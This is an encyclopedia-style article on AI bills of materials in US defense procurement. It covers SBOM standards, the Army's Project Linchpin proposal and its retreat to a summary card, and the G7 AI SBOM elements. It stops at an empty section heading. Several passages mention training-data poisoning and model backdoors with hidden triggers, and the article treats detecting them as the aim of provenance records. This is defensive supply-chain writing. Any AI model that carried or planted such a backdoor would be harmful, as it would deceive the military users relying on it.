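# AI Bills of Materials in Defense Procurement

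## What a bill of materials is and what an AI model is made from

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a record of what went into an AI system: the model its developer started from, the training data, the firms that labelled that data, the software and the training steps. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. The subject entered defense procurement in 2023, when the US Army proposed to ask its contractors for AI BOMs. Buyers and sellers of military AI have disagreed since then about how much such a record should contain, whether it would give away trade secrets, and whether tests and signed evidence would serve the Pentagon better. (The Pentagon here means the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since 2025.)

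### The software bill of materials

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces bills of materials to the engineering drawings of the First World War, which itemised the parts of a weapon and the quantity of each. In the 1960s IBM built a database to track the millions of parts in NASA's Apollo spacecraft. Software engineers took up the idea later, at first for legal reasons. They were building products from open-source code, which anyone may reuse under the terms of a licence, and had to keep track of the licences. SPDX, a standard format for such lists, appeared in 2011. The OWASP Foundation, a software-security non-profit, released a rival format, CycloneDX, in 2018 with security flaws in mind.

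The US government's definition of a software bill of materials (SBOM) comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (July 2021) defines an SBOM as a formal record of the components in a piece of software and their supply chain relationships. NTIA asked for seven pieces of information. Five describe each component: its supplier, name, version, any other unique identifier, and dependency relationship, meaning which component contains which. The other two are who compiled the list and when.

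The dependency field turns a flat list of components into a tree. A video viewer may include an image library, which includes a compression library, which has its own dependencies. Engineers call the layers below the image library transitive dependencies. The viewer's developers did not choose them and may not have heard of them.

An SBOM's security value comes from matching its components against public databases of known flaws, since the SBOM itself does not show whether the software is safe. Two common identifiers used for this matching are the Common Platform Enumeration, a naming scheme for software products, and the package URL, which gives a package's name, version and place of origin in one line. The buyer's scanning tool looks up each component's identifier and version to check whether anyone has reported a flaw in that version. When a new flaw becomes public, the buyer can repeat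 the search across every SBOM on file without opening the software itself. If the list is complete, the buyer can also rule out flaws in components that do not appear on it, but an incomplete list can lead the buyer to rule out a flaw that the software contains.

NTIA advised suppliers to keep data on known flaws out of the SBOM, because the SBOM stays accurate for the build it describes, while researchers keep finding new flaws. Many known flaws in listed components also turn out to be harmless in the finished product, since the compiler may have removed the faulty code or the program may never run it. NTIA cited vendors' data suggesting that only a small share of vulnerable components have any security impact where the software runs. Suppliers can therefore issue a companion notice, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), which marks a product as "affected" or "not affected" by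 a given flaw.

### Executive Order 14028 and Log4j

In 2021 the SBOM went from a specialist's tool to government policy. In May President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), which gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM. NTIA published them in July. The order also has a clause on "providing a purchaser a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product", directly or on a public website, as quoted by Tidelift, a software company. Zhang and colleagues describe the order as a mandate for software sold to federal agencies. NTIA, however, warned readers not to interpret its minimum elements as new federal requirements, so on its reading an agency that wants an SBOM still has to ask for one.

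In December 2021, seven months after the order, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j that let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Log4j is a free component that, according to the news site HSToday, a wide range of consumer and business software uses to log security and performance information. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that reviewed the episode, noted that developers had built Log4j into millions of systems. Zhang and colleagues put the number of software projects with Log4j as a hidden dependency above 10 million. Anyone who ran software had to work out which of their programs contained it, even if it sat several layers down the tree and no manual mentioned it. The board expected vulnerable copies to survive for "a decade or longer", as McKeon reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board Declares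 Log4j An "Endemic Vulnerability"*.

An organisation with SBOMs for all its software could have answered the Log4j question with a search, so the episode became the standard argument for them. The European Union followed with the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defense agency, took over the minimum elements and revised them with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from thirteen other countries. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a field for each component's hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. The agencies also asked whoever compiles the list to state, for every gap, whether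 the information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

### How a developer makes a military model

In an invented example, a military office wants to buy software that marks vehicles in drone video so that analysts need not watch every minute of it. The developer starts with a base model, an already trained model that it can adapt. This base model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber agencies of the G7 countries, treats open weights, open data and open training as separate things that a model's licence may or may not grant. The developer may therefore have all the base model's weights without knowing which images it was trained on.

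The base model was trained on general photographs, and vehicles look different from 3,000 metres up. The developer therefore collects 40,000 still images from drone footage for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning requires labelled images, so the developer pays a labelling vendor to draw a box around each vehicle and name its type. The vendor labels 25,000 images and subcontracts the other 15,000 to a second firm. Because the model is trained to match the labels, if the second firm's staff habitually mark buses as trucks, training will push the model towards classifying buses as trucks.

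Next comes the training pipeline, the sequence of steps, software and settings that turns data into a trained model. The pipeline resizes the images and feeds them to the model in small batches. For each batch the model outputs boxes, and the software computes a loss, L, a number that grows with the distance between those boxes and the labels. It then changes every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

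new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w changes, and η is the step size, which the developer chooses. With 16 images per batch, one pass through the 40,000 images adjusts every weight 2,500 times, and developers usually make many passes. The step size, the order of the images and the number of passes all affect the trained model, so the same data can yield different models.

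In this example, the pipeline and the finished product rely on twelve software libraries for jobs such as matrix arithmetic and decoding video. These are ordinary components, with names, version numbers and occasionally flaws like the one in Log4j. The pipeline's output is a single file of weights, which is harder to inventory. Engineers can recover much of an ordinary program's component list even when the supplier has lost the source code, because compiled software keeps recognisable pieces of its libraries. NTIA recommends this kind of binary analysis for old software. A weights file contains no such pieces. Each number in it is the net result of thousands of adjustments, and no comparable tool can recover the list of training images or the name of a labelling firm from it. Those facts are mostly lost unless someone records them during the work.

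### Who is who in the purchase

The program office is the military office that buys the system and is responsible for it. The prime contractor holds the contract with the government and delivers the whole product, in this case the video viewer, the servers and the model. A subcontractor does part of the work under an agreement with the prime contractor or another subcontractor, and has no contract with the government. The model developer trains the model. Sometimes the prime contractor does this, but in the example it has hired a smaller company, which is therefore a subcontractor. The labelling vendor is one level below that company, and the second labelling firm is one level below the vendor.

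So four contracts lie between the program office and the people who labelled 15,000 of its images. The model developer may know of the second firm, or only of the vendor that invoices it. The publisher of the base model is not part of this chain of contracts. It put the model online under a licence and may never learn that a military customer uses it.

To produce a full inventory, a supplier has to collect information from all those layers. Defense contractors already face this with ordinary components. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) advises companies interested in Golden Dome, the US missile-defense program, that they will need comprehensive bills of materials with component-level documentation throughout the supply chain.

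### What an ordinary SBOM leaves out

CISA's minimum elements apply to AI software as they do to any other software, so the prime contractor could deliver an SBOM for the vehicle-recognition system that meets them, but it would leave out most of what makes the model distinctive.

| Part of the model | In the invented example | Does the ordinary SBOM cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software libraries | Twelve | Yes, with version and identifier |
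| Weights | One file | At the supplier's choice |
| Base model | An open-weight model, downloaded | Not required |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 drone images | Not required |
| Labels | Two firms, one a subcontractor of the other | Not required |
| Training pipeline | Scripts, settings, order of steps | Its libraries perhaps, its settings no |

The weights are a borderline case because CISA allows an SBOM to "exclude non-code files", and a weights file is data. A supplier can therefore leave the file off and still meet the minimum, though a careful one will list it with a hash.

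The other omissions follow from the meaning of "dependency", which CISA defines in the 2026 edition as a relationship in which one component is "necessary for the operation of the other". That suits libraries, since the viewer will not run without them. But the finished model runs without the base model, because the pipeline has already altered the base model's numbers and saved them in a new file. It also runs without the images and the labelling firms. All of them shaped the model's behaviour, but a list of what the software needs to run omits them. An SBOM can also omit a library if the developer used it only during training and the supplier drew up the SBOM from the delivered program.

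CISA acknowledges in the same document that AI systems may have components the minimum elements do not capture. It mentions model cards and data cards, short documents that describe a model or dataset, its intended use and its known limits, as potentially useful additions, but it adds no AI-specific elements. Yet in 2023 CISA said that AI models and their dependencies, "including data", belong in SBOMs, in a statement reproduced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the AI material goes into a supplement, which is roughly what has happened. CISA refers readers to the G7 group's guidelines of May 2026, which add AI elements covering models, their lineage and their datasets. Under these guidelines, a component can be listed as "largely derived from" another, as a fine-tuned model is from its base model.

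The G7 elements are voluntary, and the group states explicitly that they create no requirements. Suitable file formats already exist. Zhang and colleagues date CycloneDX's dedicated fields for model cards and data to June 2023, so the developer in the example could already list its base model, its 40,000 images and both labelling firms in the same kind of file that lists its twelve libraries. In *Trust in Software Supply Chains*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who say they coined the term "AIBOM" for an SBOM extended in this way, saw a harder problem with suppliers, many of whom were already reluctant to disclose full SBOMs for ordinary software.

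## How the US Army proposed an AI bill of materials and then drew back

The Army ran into that reluctance as soon as it raised the subject. On 25 May 2023, Young Bang told AI companies at a meeting in Philadelphia that the service was "toying with the notion of an AI BOM", according to *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials*, a report from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. Bang was the principal deputy to the Army's acquisition chief and led many of its software reforms. He said the Army already worked to secure its supply of semiconductors and other physical components and was thinking about its digital supply chain in the same way. He worried about poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves, and about what he called Trojan triggers. Researchers usually call these backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour in a model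 that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Bang acknowledged the main objection, that an AI BOM could let the Army reverse-engineer a vendor's algorithm, depending on what information it requested. He insisted that the Army wanted to know how vendors had developed their algorithms, which parameters they had tested and which datasets they had used, not to obtain their intellectual property. But a company might well consider that information its intellectual property.

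By August he was firmer. At TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia, he called AI BOMs "critical for us", according to C4ISRNET's *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023), covering the same speech, tied the proposal to competition with China: the Army hoped to catch up by adopting more algorithms from outside firms, and it wanted to give attackers fewer openings as it did so. Bang again invited objections. He expected that companies might look at the Army's list and reply, as both outlets transcribed it, "that's basically RIP". (He may have said "our IP", which fits the sentence better and repeats his concession from May.)

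### What Project Linchpin was for

The AI BOM was part of Project Linchpin, which grew out of a problem with buying AI. Col. Chris Anderson ran the office responsible for TITAN, a ground station that gathers sensor data for targeting. TITAN's requirements called for AI, but Anderson had no mechanism for buying it, he recalled in Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. He told AFCEA that the Army had no standalone requirements documents for AI. His engineers proposed a shared pipeline for AI models, which was first meant to serve one office's programs and grew into a plan for the whole Army. Linchpin became the Army's first AI program of record, meaning an established program with its own requirements and budget.

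Bharat Patel, who led the project from July 2022, described it as "all the boring parts of AI", meaning infrastructure, standards, governance and process. *Project Linchpin*, a slide deck by Patel and Anderson, outlines the steps. The Army would start with its own data, have trusted firms label it, then train models in a secure environment, check them for Trojans and other problems, send them out over cloud and battlefield networks, and use feedback from the field to improve the next version.

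Linchpin's managers also wanted to separate the model from the software around it, so that the Army could replace one without the other. They had reason to expect to replace models often. In DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin*, Patel pointed out that a computer-vision model made for Europe will not work unaltered in the Pacific, because the trees and landscape are different. If the Army buys models separately from many firms and then retrains them, it needs a way to know what each one contains, and Linchpin proposed the AI BOM for this purpose. On conference slides from August 2023, the U.S. Army (2023) drew the project as a sports facility, with an "AI gymnasium" for training and testing, and placed the AI BOM under security and enforcement.

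In September 2023 the Army awarded the first contracts, worth up to $2 million in total, to Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, and Red Hat, an open-source software company, to research the design principles of traceability, observability, replaceability and consumability. Volkwine (2024) reported in *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* that xTechPrime, a prize competition for small businesses, led to two further contracts worth almost $4 million in total. The winners were Latent AI and Enveil.

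### The request of October 2023

The U.S. Army formally presented the idea to industry on 30 October 2023 in *Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill of Materials for AI/ML Ops* (2023), a request for information, which is a form of market research. Responding was optional and would not affect a company's later bids. The Army promised neither payment nor a contract. It asked for responses of seven pages or fewer by 1 December and would treat as confidential only what companies marked as such. The Army never required an AI BOM under this notice, so it later drew back only from a proposal.

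The Army described the AI BOM as "a novel concept created by Project Linchpin", according to DefenseScoop's *Army issues new RFIs for Project Linchpin artificial intelligence initiative*. Xia and colleagues, as noted above, lay claim to the term as well. The Army wanted at least three parts, which would look like this for the invented vehicle-recognition system:

| Part | What the Army wanted in it | In the invented example |
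|---|---|---|
| SBOM | The components used to build and validate the model, and their supply chain relationships | The twelve libraries, including any that the developer used only in training |
| Model details | Properties, architecture, training data, hyperparameters, intended use | The type of model, the 40,000 drone images, the step size, the task of marking vehicles for analysts |
| Data lineage | The "lineage and pedigree" of the data behind the model | Where the drone images came from and who handled them |

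Architecture here means the arrangement of a model's layers of computation. Hyperparameters are training settings the developer chooses, such as the step size or the number of images per batch.

The SBOM in the top row would go further than an ordinary one by including the tools used to build and check the model. The other two rows are less clear. DefenseScoop's summary has no separate entry for the base model, though it could fall under the model's properties or its supply chain. The second labelling firm might not appear either, since *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends that the Army add labelling procedures.

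The Army then asked companies about the concept's pros and cons, the technical means of producing each part automatically, the tools, processes and skills that an AI pipeline would need, and the estimated cost. It also asked for alternatives that might address the same weaknesses, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army moving out on AI BOM concept for Project Linchpin*. Automation made sense for Linchpin because, if the Army retrained a model for each theatre, every version would need its own record, and few people would maintain those records by hand.

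On the same day, the Army published a companion request about computer vision. The Army asked what companies would charge to deliver trained models that detect objects in imagery from ground vehicles and satellites, and how they would handle the intellectual property. Two days later, Linchpin formally entered the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway.

While it waited for answers, the Army also funded technical defenses. In late 2023 Bang asked the office that runs the Army's prize competitions to look for small businesses that could protect AI against attack. The office opened xTechScalable AI in December, with $370,000 in prizes and up to $8 million in follow-on contracts. A second round in March 2024 offered up to $603,000 in prizes. Two of its three topics were automated risk management and methods for testing AI pipelines.

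### The "baseball card" of April 2024

Bang, Patel and the Army's director of prize competitions met reporters at the Pentagon on 22 April 2024. Bang said the Army had listened to industry and was now working more on an "AI summary card". He compared it to a baseball card, with certain statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. It would be less detailed than an AI BOM and so less threatening to companies that feared for their trade secrets. He said the Army wanted to understand the security risks better and had never meant to reverse-engineer anyone's product.

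News outlets disagreed about whether the Army had dropped the AI BOM. Breaking Defense called it "now-abandoned" and attributed its end to an outcry from industry. DefenseScoop reported that Bang's team was holding more sessions with companies to work out a path forward on a "potential need" to request AI BOMs. *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024) reported that the Army was revising the effort and switching to the card, with further industry meetings planned. DefenseScoop put the number of companies Linchpin's staff had met at more than 250, and Breaking Defense put it at over 450.

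DefenseScoop's account is closer to what Bang said that day, since none of the quotations contains an outright cancellation, but later events fit Breaking Defense's account better. That September, Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* reported that the Army had "opted against moving ahead with a formal AI BOM policy". Linchpin's slides had already changed by then. The August 2023 slides included the AI BOM, but by April 2024 the text of the project's slides covered a layered defense framework and model cards, with no AI BOM.

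The card left some of the Army's questions open. At the same briefing, Patel said that when a model began as an open-source project, he wanted to know how the original was trained, who had touched it and whether anyone could have poisoned it. Bang described the card as a few statistics and an intended use, which does not obviously cover any of that. Federal News Network later likened it to the model cards that AI developers already publish, which usually give some information about the earlier models a developer relied on, so the card might have named the base model. The Army did not publish a list of the card's fields with these announcements, so it is hard to be sure what the card would have included.

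The Army also remained interested in AI BOMs as a tool. In October 2024, *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024) listed ModelInspector among the 16 finalists of the second xTechScalable AI round. ModelInspector, a Trail of Bits product, builds an AI BOM for a system and analyses it for weaknesses, including risks of data leakage. A buyer that can generate an AI BOM itself has less need to demand one, at least for the parts that a tool can recover from the system.

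### Separate policies for software, models and data

By August 2024 the Army was pursuing the three parts of the AI BOM separately. The software part advanced furthest. On 16 August Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief and Bang's superior, signed the *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024). Program offices must now write SBOM requirements into new contracts, extend them to subcontractors at all levels, collect the SBOMs and monitor them for vulnerabilities. If a vendor offers the government fewer rights to use an SBOM than the government needs, the program office must negotiate for more. Each office stores its SBOMs wherever it or its parent organisation chooses.

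Bush's definition of covered software includes commercial products, open-source code, and programs that contractors wrote with government money or their own. The memo requires an office to obtain an SBOM for an off-the-shelf product only "where an SBOM is commercially available", although Federal News Network reported that SBOMs would be mandatory for these products too. Cloud services are exempt "at this time".

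The policy does not mention AI, models or training data, and it covers AI products only as software. The contractor in the invented example would have to give the program office a list of its libraries, but the memo does not require it to name the base model, the drone images or the two labelling firms. If the contractor ran the model as a cloud service, it would not have to provide an SBOM for that service. Bush gave his staff 90 days to write sample contract language and an implementation guide, and program offices had another 90 days to start including the requirement. The guide could have asked for more about models, though the memo does not call for this.

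Bang met less resistance from companies over SBOMs than over AI BOMs. He told the 2024 TechNet conference that more than 90 percent of people in industry were "much better aligned" with SBOMs. He said they disliked the federal government's push for attestations, in this case signed statements that the supplier had followed secure development practices.

At the same conference Bang promised two more policies, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army Signs Software Bill of Materials* (2024). One would create the AI summary card and the other a data bill of materials. For data, the Army intended to keep the stricter approach of an itemised list, though officials had not fully described what the list would include. The Army therefore still planned to cover data lineage, the third part of the 2023 request, but in a separate policy. Bang expected both policies in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30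 September 2025.

Neither seems to have appeared in public. Bang's August 2024 forecast appears to be the last public statement about the summary card. The published record does not show whether the Army used such a card inside its program offices, merged the idea into the model cards that Linchpin's slides already listed, or dropped it. Bush had left the acquisition post by November 2025, so any policy not released by then would have needed a new sponsor.

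### The risk framework

Bang turned from the AI BOM to building up the Army's own ability to test models, according to Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024). In May 2024 he and Jennifer Swanson, his chief aide for software, presented a plan called #DefendAI, which sorted AI systems by the damage that a compromised one could do. Weapons and tactical systems would need defenses tailored to each use. Accounting software and public websites could share reusable defenses, and isolated or purely internal systems would get only the light protections that Linchpin's platform already had. Bang wanted to automate the process so that the Army could adopt companies' algorithms faster.

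On 31 July the Army released for comment a first version of the plan, which it also called the AI Layered Defense Framework. Bang's staff had identified about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls against them, and he asked companies to find the gaps. Commanders would then consider these controls when deciding whether a model was safe enough for a weapon.

The framework was still being developed in December, when Swanson (2024), in *The Calculus of Caution*, described it as a toolkit for program managers to assess their own systems. Every AI tool would get a basic layer of protection, and the Army would reserve its most advanced defenses for models that must not be compromised. Swanson wrote that her organisation was committed to exploring ways to detect Trojaned data in large public datasets and to catch backdoors before deployment. The Army had shelved its request for suppliers'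 records but was still researching dependable ways to find the same problems itself.

Swanson's article appears to be the last substantial public account of the framework. No public record shows whether the Army finished it or whether program managers use it.

### What happened to Linchpin

At the end of 2024, *PEO Enterprise hot technology of 2025* (Christ, 2024) reported that Linchpin would receive funding in fiscal year 2026 and that the Army would expand the program from then until 2030. Instead the Army reorganised. In October 2025 Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, the new head of the office that had created Linchpin, announced that the project would probably be renamed "AI and ML tools" and move under the Army's next-generation network. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) quotes him as saying that he did not see the Army "walking away from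 that capability".

European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (November 2025) still used the project's old name and described it as active, using software bills of materials to document components and track where data came from. If that is accurate, some of the record-keeping behind the AI BOM outlasted the proposal, though the article does not specify what suppliers had to hand over.

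By December 2025 Anderson, whose engineers had first suggested Linchpin, was project manager for data and AI in the Army's command-and-control and network organisation. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) quoted Anderson's colleague Joe Welch on a pipeline that would quickly bring in new models to fill the Army's gaps and let soldiers fine-tune them in the field. That is close to Linchpin's original purpose, but the article does not mention Linchpin by name.

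The Army took up similar work in 2026 with its Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence initiative, or ARIA, which came out of an exercise with about 20 companies at the Pentagon. Part of ARIA is a "model armory" to deliver AI tools to soldiers at the front, according to Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026). It remains unclear what companies must disclose about a model before it enters the armory.

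For ordinary software, the Army has kept building on the 2024 policy. In October 2026 it was about to launch Project Gatekeeper, which uses AI to scan vendors' code for vulnerabilities and to draft the paperwork for approving commercial software on Defense Department networks. Army officials also expect the project to give them a better view of SBOMs, according to MeriTalk's *Army to Launch AI-Powered Project Gatekeeper This Week*. Before submitting a product, a vendor must find an Army customer with an operational need for it.

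## The case for a full record, entry by entry

Supporters of a full record argue that the software list the Army's 2024 policy requires is not enough, because a program office will eventually need facts about the model and its data, most of which it cannot work out from the finished product. The argument is stronger for some entries than for others. An office can run its own tests if the record omits test results, but it may have no way to find out which firm labelled the data if the record doesn't name it.

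The Institute for Security and Technology adds an economic argument. If buyers can see where a supplier got its data and models, they can avoid careless suppliers, and suppliers who expect this have a reason to be careful.

### What the existing schemes cover

CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published *Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group drew up the list between August 2025 and February 2026 as an addition to the ordinary SBOM. It has seven clusters:

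| Cluster | Elements | What the supplier would record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the record, when and with which tool, with a digital signature |
| System | 9 | The whole system's name, version, components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, lineage, architecture, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, hash, statistics, sensitivity and licence |
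| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to any list of its hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measures such as resistance to manipulation; operating measures such as uptime |

The list has 50 elements, though the Institute for Security and Technology counts 48. Allan Friedman, who led the government's SBOM work at NTIA and CISA, wrote the institute's memo with Nick Leiserson. They doubt that the list works as a minimum, because it is voluntary and because an entry such as "security controls" is so open-ended that two suppliers could fill it in quite differently. They suggest 21 fields on models and datasets as a starting point for talks with industry.

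The G7 group also considered a separate element for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out, noting that countries may handle autonomy in other ways, including safety rules. A military buyer would probably want it included.

Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, wrote with military buyers in mind. He is a US Navy lieutenant, and his paper, which gives his own views and not the Navy's, appeared in the proceedings of the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium. His AI BOM has seven parts:

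1. a model card
2. a data card
3. a "training provenance chain", which covers how the developer produced the model
4. a list of pre-trained components, with their licences and origins
5. a list of software dependencies
6. the results of security tests in which testers attack the model
7. the government's rights in each component

Courtney wants this record to accompany a model whenever one service passes it to another. He argues that, at present, if the Air Force had certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy's testers would start over before using it on ship turbines. He proposes three levels of review. Low-risk tools such as chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours, based on the AI BOM. Models that support a mission, such as the engine model, would get a 15-day review, with the AI BOM as the testers' starting evidence. Weapons and other safety-critical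 systems would still go through the full process. Courtney acknowledges that he does not estimate what any of this would cost.

SPDX and CycloneDX are file formats that mostly settle how a supplier records facts, and they make only a few facts compulsory. SPDX's *AI* profile, which covers AI models, requires every model to have a declared licence, which its publisher states, and a concluded licence, which the record's compiler believes to apply. The *Dataset* profile has the same rule for datasets. But according to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a reference page, the fields for a model's type, limitations, training and hyperparameters are optional. A supplier can therefore meet the licence rule and leave the training fields blank.

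In January 2026 SPDX issued a release candidate of version 3.1 for testing. It updates the AI and dataset profiles and adds new ones, including hardware and safety (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and dataset profiles, says the examples still to come include buyers checking an SBOM before purchase.

CycloneDX has a separate component type for models, with a model card attached, and records a dataset as a component of type "data". A contributor to sbomqs, a tool that scores SBOMs, mapped AI elements to the format this way in sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*. Suppliers can also add their own fields to CycloneDX. The extension in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds a hash of the model, a structured description of its training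 data and the settings under which it ran.

### Model identity and base model

If the Army retrains its models for each theatre, an office may soon own a European version of the vehicle-recognition model, a Pacific version and several updates of both. Each would be a file of numbers, the same size as the others. If the developer warns that one version fails in fog, the office has to find every server that runs it. Names are unreliable because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, suppliers reuse and abbreviate them. If the record includes each version's hash, the office can compute the hash of the file on each server and look for a match. Without the record, the office could learn from the hashes only which servers hold identical files, not which version they hold.

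The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes both the hash and the algorithm used to compute it. Its definition, taken from ordinary software, refers to an "executable component artifact". A weights file does not fit that description, but the group gives weights as an example, so they evidently count.

The base model entry addresses the AI version of the Log4j problem. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, every program office would want to know which of its systems descended from that model. Hashes would not reveal this, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. An engineer might notice a resemblance by comparing a system's weights with the original model's, since fine-tuning often changes most weights only slightly. But the engineer would need access to both files and would have to repeat the comparison for every suspect pair. If each record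 named the base model, the office could search the records for systems to test, though the search would not show whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning.

The same entry would let an office respond to a ban on particular suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this with an existing rule requiring government contractors to certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies. For a similar rule on models, the record would have to list a model's supplier separately from its origin, as the institute's field list does, because the developer may have downloaded the base model from a hosting site that had no part in training it. The institute also warns that lineage becomes hard to state precisely once a developer has merged several models or retrained one extensively.

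### Training data and labels

A program office that plans to use the vehicle-recognition model in northern Norway needs to know whether the training images include snow. If the record had a data entry, the office could check this before signing the contract. Without one, it could test the model, but only if it already had labelled pictures of snowy roads.

The entry for training data matters even more for testing. The Pentagon's testing manual, as Courtney quotes it, requires the government's test data to be "independent of the contractor's training data". Models tend to score better on images they trained on, so any overlap inflates the result. If the government and the contractor took images from the same archive of drone footage, the testers cannot rule out overlap unless they know which footage the contractor used. Even a buyer who would rather rely on tests than on records therefore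 needs this entry.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes a hash of each dataset. One hash for all 40,000 images would show whether two copies of the dataset were identical, but not whether 500 of the government's test images were also in the training set, because the hash of the whole set changes if a single image differs. To reveal that overlap, the supplier would have to list a hash for every image. With SHA-256, a common algorithm that produces 32-byte hashes, the list would take up 40,000 × 32 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. The list would catch only exact copies. Two frames taken a second apart on the same flight look almost the same but have completely different hashes, so the office would also need a list of flights.

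Much of the data entry for the base model's general photographs will often be empty. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the origin, lineage and country of origin of training data to be missing for many of the most widely used commercial models, because their developers treat these facts as trade secrets. Even a willing supplier will find some facts hard to state, because modern datasets often combine material from many countries and a developer may not know how an earlier owner cleaned the data. The institute would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps as "known unknowns". An office that can see the gaps can test more heavily or ask for a different base model.

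The labelling entry is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that in the running example the vendor kept the 25,000 summer images and passed the 15,000 winter images to the subcontractor that mistakes buses for trucks. The finished model then tends to make the same mistake when there is snow on the ground. Someone could find the wrong labels by looking through the winter images, even without knowing who drew them. But the office needs the subcontractor's name to find out which of its other systems learned from that firm's labels and who has had access to the drone footage.

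The firm's name also helps the office judge how far to trust a test. If the subcontractor labelled the test images as well, the test data contain the same mistake as the training data. A model that calls a bus a truck is then scored as correct, and the better it has learned the mistake, the higher it scores.

A record of the labelling procedure would show whether the subcontractor's staff misread their instructions or followed them. The instructions may have told them to label all large vehicles "truck". Courtney describes a similar problem between services. If the Army and Navy follow different labelling conventions, the Army cannot simply fine-tune a Navy model on its own data, and its testers have to reformat their data before they can check the model.

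### Training steps and software

Once the office has found the bad labels, it will want them corrected and the model retrained. Engineers can continue training from the finished weights, but they need the base model, the data and the pipeline's steps and settings to repeat the original process with better labels. They need the same things if the developer goes out of business or asks too much for a Pacific version. The office can tell from the pipeline entry whether anyone except the developer could rebuild the model.

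Courtney would have suppliers record the hyperparameters, the training infrastructure and any intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training. Engineers who find a mistake in the later stages can go back to a checkpoint saved before it. The G7 elements are looser, listing hyperparameters among the examples of a model's properties and allowing a link to documentation for the training itself.

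The file formats can hold a fair amount of this. SPDX's *hyperparameter* entry stores each setting as a name with a value. In one SPDX sample file, the setting "epoch" has the value 100, meaning 100 passes through the data. Other details, such as the source of the data, the fine-tuning and the training algorithm, go into the free-text field *informationAboutTraining*. Software cannot reliably compare free text across hundreds of records. SPDX also has a build profile for the start and end times, parameters and software environment of a software build, which a supplier could perhaps adapt to log a training run.

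Radanliev and colleagues tested whether software could compile such a record without much human help. They ran a cancer-prediction model in a simulated version of the secure environments that researchers use for sensitive data, and compared manual notes, an ordinary SBOM and an AI BOM that software agents compiled automatically. They reported 98.7 percent "reproducibility fidelity" for their system, based on rerunning the work and comparing the outputs, and a 63 percent cut in manual oversight. This suggests that record-keeping can take little human effort when one organisation controls the whole environment. It is weaker evidence for a defense supply chain, where a firm two contracts away from the developer holds the facts about labelling and no agent in the training pipeline can observe them.

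The software entry is the easiest to justify because it is the ordinary SBOM, which the Institute for Security and Technology treats as a compulsory part of any AI BOM. For an AI system, though, it matters when the supplier compiled the list. The G7 elements include a "generation context", which shows whether the SBOM dates from before, during or after the build. If an attacker had slipped malicious code into a library that the developer used only in training, the office would need a list from that stage to discover the problem.

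### Test results, licences and government rights

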